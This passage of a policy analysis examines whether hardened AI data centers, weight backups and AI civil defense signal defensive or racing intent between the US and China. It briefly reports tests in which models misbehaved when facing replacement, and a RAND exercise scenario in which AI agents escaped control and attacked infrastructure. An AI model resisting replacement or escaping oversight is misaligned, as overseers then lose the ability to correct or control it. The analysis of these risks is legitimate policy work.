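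The claim that protected states would hurry less is weaker. Fear of attack is only one reason to rush, and a company trying to beat its competitors would hurry just as much if its compute were underground. In the policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views of the advantage from getting AGI first influenced how seriously they considered steps that could help American AI but unsettle relations with China. Putting compute in bunkers would not change those views. Rideout's countermeasures might do more to reduce the rush, since they would limit what the winner could do with its lead.

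Researchers also disagree about whether slowing down would be good. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security, so slowing down should reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable.

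### What a surviving training cluster would do

Protected compute differs most from a nuclear deterrent in that a training cluster keeps producing better models whether or not anyone attacks, while a missile in a silo sits idle unless someone attacks its owner. A rival that keeps the peace is no worse off for being unable to destroy the missile, but it may fall further behind every month if it cannot destroy the cluster.

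Two countries can both have enough missiles to retaliate, but they cannot both be ahead in AI. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a similar objection to Rideout, arguing that nuclear weapons do not improve themselves but AGI might, so a country that rode out the transition could "merely postpone strategic irrelevance."

Silos and bunkers also deter in different ways. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, from punishment, which makes the attacker lose more than it gains. A silo protects the missiles needed for punishment, while a bunker for AI chips mainly provides denial, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear missiles even if it lost every chip. Denial has the advantage of working even if nobody knows who the attacker was. But the attacks that are easiest to disown are hacking and sabotage by insiders,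 and a bunker does little to stop either.

Supporters of protection can reply that surviving compute would also help its owner defend itself and recover. The owner could run models to find and repair software flaws, keep military communications working, and help restart a damaged power grid. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects that if AGI greatly improves cyberattacks, it should also greatly improve defense, for example by finding and disabling intrusions quickly. Protecting the models would keep this help available in a war. It would also remove a temptation to act early like the one that exposed bombers once created.

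This reply is persuasive for compute that runs models, but much less so for compute that trains them. A model with a trillion weights that takes up two terabytes would just fit on ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. About 16 chips would leave enough spare memory to run it, so a bunker with 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies. The largest training clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. A state could therefore protect a small reserve for wartime defense and leave its training clusters exposed, which would preserve most of a rival's leverage over the race.

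Sixty copies might not be enough to defend a large country's networks, and the owner could also use them to attack other networks. They could also do AI research, but on a small scale compared with the 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined when they described how a lead in AI might keep widening. A much larger protected reserve would be harder to tell apart from compute protected for a bid for dominance, even if its owner never trained a model on it.

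The objection about training also depends on how quickly a lead turns into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise concludes that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. If this is right, a rival can live with a cluster's survival because the competition remains an ordinary one, but the rival would fear that survival if a few months of uninterrupted training could decide the outcome.

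### A leader and a follower

Suppose one country is 6 months ahead of another in AI. An attack would set an exposed program back by 12 months and a hardened one by 1 month. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but if one's compute were attacked, it would first try to respond by attacking the other's compute. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be afterward.

| Who has hardened | Only the follower attacks | Only the leader attacks | Each attacks the other |
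|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Follower ahead by 6 months | Leader ahead by 18 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| **Both** | Leader ahead by 5 | Leader ahead by 7 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| **Only the leader** | Leader ahead by 5 | Leader ahead by 18 | Leader ahead by 17 |
| **Only the follower** | Follower ahead by 6 | Leader ahead by 7 | Follower ahead by 5 |

When neither country has hardened its data centers, the follower could take the lead by sabotaging the leader's, but only if the leader does not respond. If the leader responds in kind, both lose a year and the gap stays the same. The follower therefore has most reason to try sabotage that it can deny. It can infer little about the leader's aims from the exposed data centers, since the leader might be peaceful or might not have started hardening them yet.

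When both sides have hardened their AI compute, neither can change the gap between them much by force, which is the outcome Mazarr wants. The follower can still buy more chips, spy, or steal the leader's weights. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and China could do the same if it were behind.

Because the follower built its own bunkers out of fear, it should also find the leader's motives easier to understand. But Butterfield warned that national leaders often fail to recognize in others the fear they feel themselves.

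Mutual hardening also removes something that might slow the race. Delaney describes the hope behind MAIM, which is that the United States and China would advance slowly together because each could sabotage the other. If both programs are protected, nothing in the table stops the leader from pulling further ahead. War becomes less attractive, but the follower may be no less afraid of losing the race.

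The hardest case is when only the leader has hardened its compute. If the two countries attack each other's compute, the leader's advantage grows from 6 months to 17. The follower can still hack the site, recruit someone inside it, threaten targets unrelated to AI, or attack before the bunker is finished. But the leader can attack the follower's data centers and lose only a month if the follower retaliates against its compute. The leader may have wanted only protection, but hardening also gives it a better option to strike first, as a partial missile defense might.

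What the follower could infer about the leader's intent would depend partly on whether the leader had other enemies. If drones from a third country had already hit the leader's data centers, the follower could infer little from the bunker. If the follower were the only country able to attack the data centers, it would know the bunker was built to guard against it, but not whether the leader had acted out of fear or ambition.

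Research on preventive war makes protecting only the leader's compute look worse for the follower. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think such a war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, the protection would shield the country with more reason to attack.

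Two countries that both intend to harden could still pass through this stage, because one will probably finish first. The leader may have more money for construction, but Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's, so Beijing might find it easier to order companies to move underground.

### Why the follower's bunker looks different

Hardened data centers are weaker evidence of a bid to win when the country building them is behind in AI. That country has no lead to protect, and it has good reason to fear an attack by a leader that wants to stay ahead. In August 2026 CNAS advised American officials to rehearse how and when they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. A Chinese official who read this could want data centers deeper underground without having any ambition to dominate the world.

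The leader still loses leverage. If only the follower has hardened its compute, it could attack the leader's compute and end up five months ahead, even after the leader retaliated against the follower's data centers. The leader would have to threaten something other than data centers, which might mean a wider war. The follower's hardening could also remind American officials of Fordow, where a weaker state protected an unfinished program from stronger ones.

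The innocent explanation, that the follower's bunker is a refuge, would become less convincing if the follower were catching up quickly. A leader that accepted it when the follower was two years behind might doubt it when the gap was two months. The explanation would also be less convincing if the follower had stolen the leader's weights, since it could then run the leader's best model where the leader could not reach it.

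### Sabotage in RAND's model of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study how the United States and China might behave. In the simplest version, a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition and instability worse.

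Repeated rounds can help players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. In Root's model, conditions for cooperation appear when both countries face growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others, or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

A simple Prisoner's Dilemma shows what protection could change, although protection is not among the factors Root adds. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate, and successful sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 3 and raises the saboteur's by 1. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. If both sabotage, each gets 1, so each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does.

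Now suppose both countries harden their compute so well that sabotage has no effect and lowers the saboteur's own payoff by 1. Each gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by attempting sabotage, again whatever the other does, so both cooperate. This is the strongest version of the argument for protection, though the model leaves out the possibility that the countries stop sabotaging each other and race harder instead.

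If only the leader hardens its compute, it still gains by sabotaging the follower, but the follower's sabotage no longer works. The leader's payoff is 4 and the follower's is 0. If the follower also hardens, both get 3. The leader would therefore have a reason to object to the follower's bunkers, even if it had built its own purely for safety.

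## What weight backups and AI civil defense would tell a rival

A rival has less reason to object to weight backups and AI civil defense than to a bunker, because neither protects a training cluster from attack. But a backup can help a state race if enough chips survive with it, and civil defense can make a state more willing to take risks.

### What a backup contains

The smallest useful backup is a finished model's weights. A developer could send a trillion weights to another continent in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. To resume an interrupted training run, the developer needs a checkpoint, a larger snapshot that also records how training was adjusting each weight. *Backup and Recovery for AI*, a guide from the data center contractor Introl, puts checkpoints at about 10 terabytes each and the largest training datasets at 100 petabytes, or 10,000 times as much.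 The text used to train a language model takes up far less space. Twenty trillion word fragments at four bytes each come to 80 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large drives.

The know-how may be the smallest item. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, warns that the secret methods behind a model can amount to a couple of lines of code. A state that saved only the weights could run its old model, but it would need its engineers or their notes to train the next one.

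### What a copy saves after an attack

In late April 2026, Amazon expected repairs to its damaged Gulf data centers to take several months and told customers to use remote backups to restore whatever they could not reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones," separate groups of data centers among which customers can spread their data. The attacks in Bahrain damaged several zones at once, more than Amazon had designed even its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). An AI developer that kept its only backup of a model's weights in the same city as the original would run the same risk.

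A remote checkpoint would save the most work near the end of a training run. Suppose a run takes 100 days and an attack wrecks the cluster on day 90. If no checkpoint survives, the developer loses 90 days of work. If it was sending a checkpoint to a distant site every day, it loses at most one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move its training to another facility after an attack, though it would need another large cluster there. A recent checkpoint would make the recovery much faster.

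A rival therefore can no longer erase past work but can still delay future work. It may also lose the option of covertly degrading a training run, a form of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. An owner who discovers the sabotage can go back to an earlier checkpoint, unless it began so long ago that every stored copy contains it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the number of workable sabotage methods could fall to zero as states strengthen their defenses and use up the methods they have, which would make deterrence by sabotage unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a dangerous earlier stage, in which AI projects resist hacking and other sabotage so well that only missile strikes remain. Weight backups contribute a little to this problem because they make attacks on files less effective but leave the chips exposed. A rival that had planned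 to corrupt a model quietly might have to choose between bombing the cluster and leaving it alone, and would probably leave it alone if the owner had nuclear weapons.

### Who recovers first

Backups would make the biggest difference if two countries attacked each other's compute. Suppose each loses its largest clusters and needs a year to rebuild them, then another four months to train a model to the old standard. A country with no copy of its best model would be without it for 16 months, while a country with a copy could have it running within days on a few dozen surviving chips from universities or cloud companies. If only one side had copies, the prospect of recovering first might make it more willing to attack.

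This advantage would be hard to keep. Once the other country learned of the backups, it could make its own in an afternoon for the price of a few drives, without making anyone else less safe. A country that falls behind in building bunkers, by contrast, may stay behind for years.

The main reason to hesitate over backing up model weights is the risk of theft. Anyone who obtains the weights gets "direct access to the crown jewels" of an AI organization's work, according to RAND's study of how to secure them. Each spare copy gives thieves another target, so a rival that would rather steal a model than destroy it might welcome a backup. The owner can encrypt the copy and store the key elsewhere, but then the backup is usable only if the key also survives an attack.

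### Why a backup reveals so little

A racing state would want backups because its lead consists largely of the models it has trained, and a defensive state would want them to avoid paying to train the same model twice. Both would have reason to keep backups even without a foreign enemy, since fires, faulty drives and criminals also destroy files. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from American and allied security agencies, recommends disaster recovery plans and backups that nobody can alter as part of ordinary security.

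Satellites also can't see a drive in a vault, so foreign officials would seldom learn of a particular copy. They should assume that every competent developer keeps backups. Suppose 95 percent of defensive builders and 98 percent of racing builders do. If the observer in the earlier example, who is 75 percent sure that a builder is defensive, learned that the builder had a backup, that confidence would fall to 74 percent.

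Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publicly promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily in-house. Its reasons have nothing to do with war. It wants to be able to bring old models back for users and researchers. It also cites tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own.

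Anthropic calls its promise to store the weights of its released models "small and low-cost." The cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with the number of models, so the company still retires them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Finding the chips to run every released model is much harder than storing the files, and a foreign government that learned of the files would learn almost nothing from them about the company's capacity to train a successor.

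### When chips sit beside the copy

A rival can infer more about an owner's plans from a backup once the owner stores chips with it, and the number and type of chips matter more than the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a facility that would only run models. Some of its links would carry data in only one direction, its software would be fixed, and few people could enter. The RAND researchers recommend such facilities for national security and emergency response, but acknowledge that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

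The design guards against theft and tampering, but a state could also build such a site inside a mountain. A state racing to develop AI would get less out of it than out of an ordinary cluster of the same size, because AI researchers constantly change their code and move results around, which the site's restrictions would hinder. A state that wanted a model to defend its networks in a war could accept those restrictions. They would make the site less alarming only if a rival knew about them and believed the owner could not quickly remove them.

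At the other extreme, a state could store its latest checkpoints, training data and code beside a hardened cluster large enough to continue the training run. This would be a bunkered training cluster and would affect a rival like any other. A rival trying to distinguish this site from an archive would learn more from its power lines and cooling equipment than from any report that it held weights.

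### What AI civil defense consists of

The measures differ by threat:

- Against engineered diseases, governments can stock reusable respirators, test sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, screen orders for synthetic DNA, improve air filtering in public buildings and prepare factories to switch quickly to new vaccines.
- Against AI-enabled cyberattacks, they can repair software flaws faster, set up emergency communications that do not rely on public networks, and keep backup systems for banks, food distributors and hospitals.
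- Against accidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, companies can limit how fast an agent acts and what it can reach. Utilities can keep manual controls, and data center operators can prepare to shut off one faulty system without closing the whole building.

Jackson, the RAND researcher who wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy, models the whole effort on Cold War civil defense and American preparations for terrorism after 2001. Many of Jackson's proposed measures are meant to protect against accidents, and some are very simple. For example, a person who lets an AI agent manage their money should have a second account that the agent cannot access.

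### Resilience as a way to compete

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever precautions people take. AI agents will add to these "normal accidents," so a country's net gain from AI will be the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The first country to develop advanced AI might therefore end up behind a more careful one.

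Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's. In an invented example, advanced AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and causes 90 in damage to the winner and 85.5 to the runner-up. The winner nets 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. If the runner-up gets the technology two years late, it overtakes the winner about six and a half years after the winner started. It catches up this quickly only because the damage is almost as large as the benefits. If AI caused the winner just 10 in damage, the runner-up would need about 360 years to catch up.

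A rival could find Jackson's argument reassuring. If careful management can make up for losing the race to advanced AI, losing is less frightening and a decisive advantage is less likely. But Jackson also concludes that resilience measures "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" and provide a backstop for riskier military uses of AI, which could reinforce a rival's suspicions. In a note, Jackson sets aside the possibility that rivals would act as spoilers because they could not tolerate a winner's monopoly, although their view of American preparations would matter most in that case.

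Jackson's survey of national strategies suggests that such preparations are not unusual. China's policy for spreading AI through its economy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The American AI Action Plan includes investment in biosecurity and in the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. Each government can see that the other has announced similar aims, so neither should infer much when the other acts on them.

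### The Robot Insurgency exercises

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 participants in all. About two thirds were analysts, and the rest were current or former American officials. They played members of the National Security Council after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

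Until then, the participants struggled mainly because the best response depended on the attacker. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help to contain it. They did not think the United States could do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in either case, such as hardening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command networks and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

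Many participants also thought the country would need resilient infrastructure, secure communications and backup systems before such a crisis began. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI agent. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Everyone in the exercises played an American official, so the results are evidence of what such officials would want but little evidence of how Beijing would respond. The "no-regret" measures might look threatening to Beijing. If Chinese officials saw the United States hardening its command networks days after an unexplained attack, they could conclude that Washington blamed them and was preparing to strike back. KGB officers similarly watched for last-minute shelter preparations as a sign of a coming attack. The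 same work would be less alarming if American officials had finished it years earlier, as many participants wished they had.

### Protection or damage limitation

A rival has some reason to welcome AI civil defense abroad. Engineered diseases and runaway AI agents can cross borders, so an outbreak that American hospitals contained would be less likely to reach China. AI civil defense also has a more plausible peaceful purpose than Cold War shelters, which guarded mainly against the other superpower. Respirators and software repairs help protect against terrorists, criminals and accidents, and respirators are also useful in ordinary epidemics.

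A suspicious rival might see these measures as damage limitation. A state that planned to attack with AI-enabled cyberweapons would first want to secure its own networks against retaliation, and one that planned to release a disease would want to protect its own people from it. These preparations would not protect the attacker from a victim's nuclear weapons, but a country that relied on the threat of cyberattack would lose much more of its ability to deter enemies.

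Civil defense could also leave a rival worse off even if the state had no hostile plans. Suppose a state would gain 10 by rushing to develop AI, but rushing carries a 10 percent chance of an accident in which the state and its rival would each lose 150. The state's expected loss is 15, so it holds back. If civil defense cuts the state's loss from an accident to 60, its expected loss falls to 6 and rushing becomes worthwhile. The rival then faces an expected loss of 15 because of the state's choice. Measures that stop an accident from spreading would reduce the rival's loss, but it would still be worse off than if the state had held back.

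It is uncertain whether leaders would reason this way. American intelligence agencies did not think shelters would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. A race for AI may be different, because the danger comes in small increments and the companies taking the risks would not bear all the consequences.

Protecting society and protecting AI compute also overlap somewhat. Jackson counts data centers as critical infrastructure, along with the power and water systems that serve them. A grid that can withstand hackers keeps both hospitals and training clusters running, so a rival that had counted on cutting the power would lose that option even if the utility meant only to protect hospitals.

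### Details that would favor one reading

How a state handles a software flaw may be the best evidence of its intentions. Suppose American officials use AI to find a flaw in software that runs power grids in both the United States and China. If they report it to the manufacturer, everyone can get the repair, but the United States gives up a way to attack that it would keep by repairing only American systems. Peaceful states also keep some flaws secret for spying, so failing to report one is only weak evidence of aggression. If 30 percent of defensive states and 5 percent of aggressive ones would report the flaw, a report multiplies the odds that the state is defensive by six, while silence lowers them by only about a quarter.

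A rival would also consider whom the measures protect. A program that gave respirators to nurses, water engineers and grocery workers would suit an outbreak from any source. One that supplied only soldiers and senior officials would look more like preparation for war, although a sensible plan for any emergency would include some of them. Protection against one particular threat would be more worrying still. Respirators filter out most airborne germs, but a state that vaccinated its troops against a disease no one else had reported would arouse suspicion.

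Governments should not publish lists of unrepaired flaws or the location of every stockpile. Hiding the program's existence is harder to justify, because civil defense works better if people know what to do. A secret program would probably protect a small group, which brings back the question of who belongs to it.

The timing of these preparations can reassure a rival or alarm it. A state that steadily improves its defenses in the years after a pandemic or a series of cyberattacks has an obvious reason to do so. One that suddenly distributes protective equipment during a confrontation may be expecting to attack or to be attacked. A rival might also worry if the state finished preparing just before it let AI systems take over their own development, though a cautious state would also want to finish preparing before that step.

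### The four measures compared

The table gives the author's assessment of how each measure would affect a nuclear-armed rival that learned of that measure but nothing else new about the state.

| Measure | Inference about intent | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Bunkered training cluster** | Weak to moderate. Both kinds of state might want one, but it costs far more than protection from drones requires. | Potentially large, if the rival expects training to bring a decisive advantage and had a usable way to stop it |
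| **Bunkered cluster that only runs models** | Weak if small; stronger as the number of chips grows | Small in the race to build better models; moderate in a war, when the owner could keep using its models |
| **Weight backup without chips** | Almost none | Small. The rival can delay the next model but cannot erase the last one. |
| **AI civil defense** | Weak, unless it is secret, sudden or reserved for leaders and troops | Small if the rival relies on nuclear deterrence; larger if it relies on cyberattack |

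## How a state could show that its hardening is defensive

A government that buries a data center to protect it from drones will want its rivals to believe that this is the reason. Saying so won't persuade them, because a government trying to win an AI race would say the same thing. To convince them, it would have to do something that a racing government would be unwilling to copy.

### What makes a reassurance believable

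In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon described two ways for a leader to convince a skeptical foreign government. The leader can do something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops, or create a penalty for breaking their word later, such as humiliation in front of voters. Fearon was mainly interested in threats, but Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a trustworthy state can prove itself by taking a step whose drawbacks would deter an untrustworthy one.

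One of Kydd's cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

A step shows that a data center's builder is defensive only if a racing builder would lose too much by taking it. Suppose either kind of builder would gain 20 if its rival believed it was defensive. If a step makes both lose 10, both will take it, and the rival learns nothing. If a defensive builder would lose 5 and a racing builder 40, only the defensive one will take it. Digging a tunnel costs both about the same, but a racing builder would give up much more by making an enforceable promise never to train models in it.

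The observer in the earlier example was about 74 percent sure that a builder with a bunker was defensive. Suppose 60 percent of defensive builders and 10 percent of racing builders would accept some limit on the bunker. A builder that accepted it would raise the observer's confidence to 94 percent, well above the 80 percent the observer needed after losing leverage. A builder that refused would lower it to 56 percent. If 95 percent of each kind would declare peaceful intentions, a declaration would leave the observer's confidence at 74 percent.

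Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a public statement a relatively weak commitment device, because a state that breaks its word risks only a loss of credibility and some social consequences. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects foreign governments to trust actions over words when the two conflict. He warns that restraint may not change their minds much, since they can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions.

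### Protecting only the machines that run models

A state could harden the data centers that run its models and leave its training clusters exposed, so that its rival could still interfere with the next model. A racing state would give up much more by doing this than a defensive one, although both would have to accept the risk that drones from a third country might wreck their training clusters.

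Governments have made dangerous technology easier to recognize in this way before. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote hardened silos and kept the space rockets above ground. Officials did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier payloads into space, but their choices also made the two easy to tell apart. Similarly, a bunker might become a sign that the machines inside it run models, if governments put only those machines underground and outsiders could check what was there.

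In August 2026, RAND researchers proposed a secure data center that shows what such a facility could look like. They aimed for Security Level 5, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. The RAND design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the protocols that connect them. The RAND researchers say builders could start now with proven technology.

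The design guards against theft and tampering, but a rival would worry that the owner could replace the fixed software or rewire the building. The access restrictions would also keep out foreign officials who wanted to confirm that the owner had done neither.

The connections between chips might be the easiest part to check. Thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas about 16 chips can run a copy of a trillion-weight model without communicating with the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore proposes limiting the speed of these connections to allow chips to run models while preventing prohibited training.

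Suppose inspectors confirmed that each group of 16 chips had only a 10-gigabit-per-second link to the rest. Sending a two-terabyte update would take about 27 minutes. If a training run needed 50,000 such exchanges, the exchanges alone would take about two and a half years. But engineers have developed methods that exchange updates much less often. If the chips exchanged updates one-hundredth as often, the total would fall to about nine days. The owner could also install faster cables after the inspectors left.

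A racing state could get some use out of the bunker even without rewiring it. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through trial and error, which requires running it many times. The bunker could run the model and send the resulting attempts to a training cluster elsewhere. It could also run AI agents that do research. A ban on training inside the bunker would therefore reassure a rival more if the bunker were small.

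### Capping the hardened share

If a state could harden only a capped share of its chips, such as a tenth, a rival would have less need to know what every chip was doing. Suppose a training run takes 100 days on the state's whole fleet. If speed scales with the number of chips, the same run would take 1,000 days on the hardened tenth. A state that lost all its other chips in an attack could still run many copies of its models for defense, but it could hardly keep up in a fast race. Under the cap, a racing state would have to leave nine tenths of its training capacity unprotected.

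The cap would reassure a rival much less late in a training run. If an attack destroyed the exposed chips on day 90 of a 100-day run and a current checkpoint survived, the hardened tenth could finish the last 10 days of work in 100 days. A rival that wanted to prevent this would have to attack earlier, when it knew less about what the model could do.

Better algorithms would also weaken it. RAND cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a run that takes 1,000 days on the hardened tenth today would take 500 days if it started in eight months, and 100 days if it started in about 27 months. A state with only the hardened tenth would finish soonest if it waited about a year for better methods and then trained for about another year, for a total of roughly 720 days instead of 1,000.

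The rival would benefit from better algorithms too, so the cap could still keep the hardened tenth far behind an intact foreign fleet. But the cap would offer less and less protection against a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a new disease. Governments worried about that would have to lower the cap over time, and the owner would probably resist giving up protected chips it had already paid for.

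The simplest way to cheat would be to build a larger hall than necessary and move chips in later. If the owner brought in another 40 percent of its fleet, the 1,000-day run would take 200 days. A limit on electricity and cooling would be harder to break than a limit on chips, because large power lines and cooling plants take time to build and appear in satellite images. The limit would still have to be revised as newer chips did more work with the same power.

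*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding computers that could not support a large training run, then checking how owners use the rest. A hardened site with a low enough power limit might qualify for exclusion, so its owner could prove that it was harmless without showing anyone its software. The limit would also make the site much less useful to a state racing to develop AI, which would give a rival some reason to accept the limit as evidence of defensive intent.

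### What inspectors would learn

Inspection could provide better evidence than a declaration, but it could also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control mostly fails because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the inspected state. An inspector at a bunker might learn the position of its ventilation shafts, the route by which American bombs reached the halls at Fordow. The inspector might also see training methods that a rival could copy.

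Vaynman and Volpe consider this problem especially severe for AI, because its military and civilian uses look alike and are found throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be an exception, because it would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. They suggest keeping its training clusters separate from the machines that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without learning military secrets. A state that hardened only the military site could open its training clusters to inspectors while letting them check only the size of the military bunker.

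This exception may be narrower than Katzke and Futerman hope, since companies also train commercial models on their largest clusters. Both writers acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a superintelligence project harder to recognize.

They also argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because both sides would gain so much from avoiding a race. In the earlier example, the observer showed restraint if it was more than two thirds sure that the builder would too. If mutual restraint were worth 10 to the observer instead of 4, it would need to be only about 22 percent sure. But governments would have to agree that a race was that dangerous, and a leader who expected to win a decisive advantage might disagree.

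Rivals have shared sensitive data before. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. This is an encouraging precedent, but an inspector who copied a file of model weights could have a working model within days, while flight data would not have let either side quickly build the other's missile.

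Watching from outside would expose fewer secrets. But Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that signals visible from outside are enough to show whether a state's use of computing power is civilian or military, or whether it is authorized. He is more hopeful about combining them with checks on hardware and software, so that a state could account for all but a small part of its computing power. He also notes that one country may control a data center in another. Chinese inspectors allowed into a bunker in the Emirates would learn little about an American company's training run unless the company cooperated too.

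A state could also let its rivals see more by leaving its networks less secure, as Delaney suggests for those who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race. A racing state would dislike this, because it could lose its lead to anyone who stole its models. A defensive state would run the same risk and could not choose which spies got in.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute it widely, and proposes special hardware to prevent this. An owner could also leave one network poorly protected as a decoy and hide its best work on another. A state that built RAND's secure data center would close off the access that Delaney's suggestion would preserve. Controlled inspection would be safer for both sides if they could agree on how to do it.

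### Hardening in step with a rival

The United States and China could agree to harden their AI compute at the same pace. If the country that was ahead waited for the other to catch up, it would show that it was not trying to make itself safe from retaliation before sabotaging the other side. But waiting would leave its data centers exposed to everyone else for longer, which would be a serious risk for a country already under attack by drones.

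The two governments would also have to decide what "the same pace" meant. Suppose the leader has 5 million chips and the follower has 1 million. If each hardens 10 percent, the leader hardens 500,000 chips and the follower 100,000. If each hardens 100,000 chips, the leader covers only 2 percent of its fleet. The leader would probably want to match percentages, while the follower would probably want to match the number of chips.

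A racing leader could follow either rule and keep pulling ahead in AI. It could also dig all its tunnels early, fill them at the agreed pace, and then move the rest of its chips in at once. The agreement would therefore have to count empty tunnels as well as occupied ones.

Helping the rival build its own bunkers would be a stronger signal, if the rival believed the offer. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share dairy equipment. Chinese officials might respond similarly to an offer from a country that restricts their access to AI chips.

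### Promising not to attack

A mutual promise not to attack AI programs, which Mazarr proposes as part of his wider strategy, would address the fear that a hardened state might feel safe enough to sabotage others. But it would do little to show that the state was not racing. A leader intent on winning would gladly sign, because the promise would protect its lead and require it to give up less than the follower, since it would forgo only attacks on a program that was already behind.

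India and Pakistan signed a promise of this kind in 1988, agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. The lists are useful because a government caught leaving out a site has to explain why. A list of AI data centers could work the same way, although it would also show an attacker where to find them.

A state would be most tempted to break such a promise when the victim would find it hardest to prove. Everyone would notice a missile strike on a data center, but a state could deny responsibility for malicious code in a training run. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks would make the promise riskier to break, and Mueller considers them desirable for any strategy.

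### A treaty on fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that rules out fortifying data centers. The ABM Treaty was more permissive, since it allowed each side a small missile defense. A similar treaty for AI might ban hardened training clusters but allow each country one hardened site for running models, with a fixed limit on its power supply.

The treaty could also allow defenses that work against weaker attackers but not against major powers. Nets, jammers and short-range interceptors can stop many of the kinds of drones that have hit data centers, but they would do little against a major power's heavy missiles. If the treaty allowed these defenses and banned deep burial, the Emirates could protect a training cluster against much of what Iran might launch, while China could still strike it. But the cluster would remain exposed to Iran's ballistic missiles, which Emirati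 officials might find unacceptable.

A government could cheat on a treaty by calling its bunker a mine or a records archive and moving chips in during a crisis. To prevent this, the treaty could restrict power lines and cooling plants at underground sites, much as the ABM Treaty restricted large radars. It would also have to cover data centers that a signatory's companies own in other countries.

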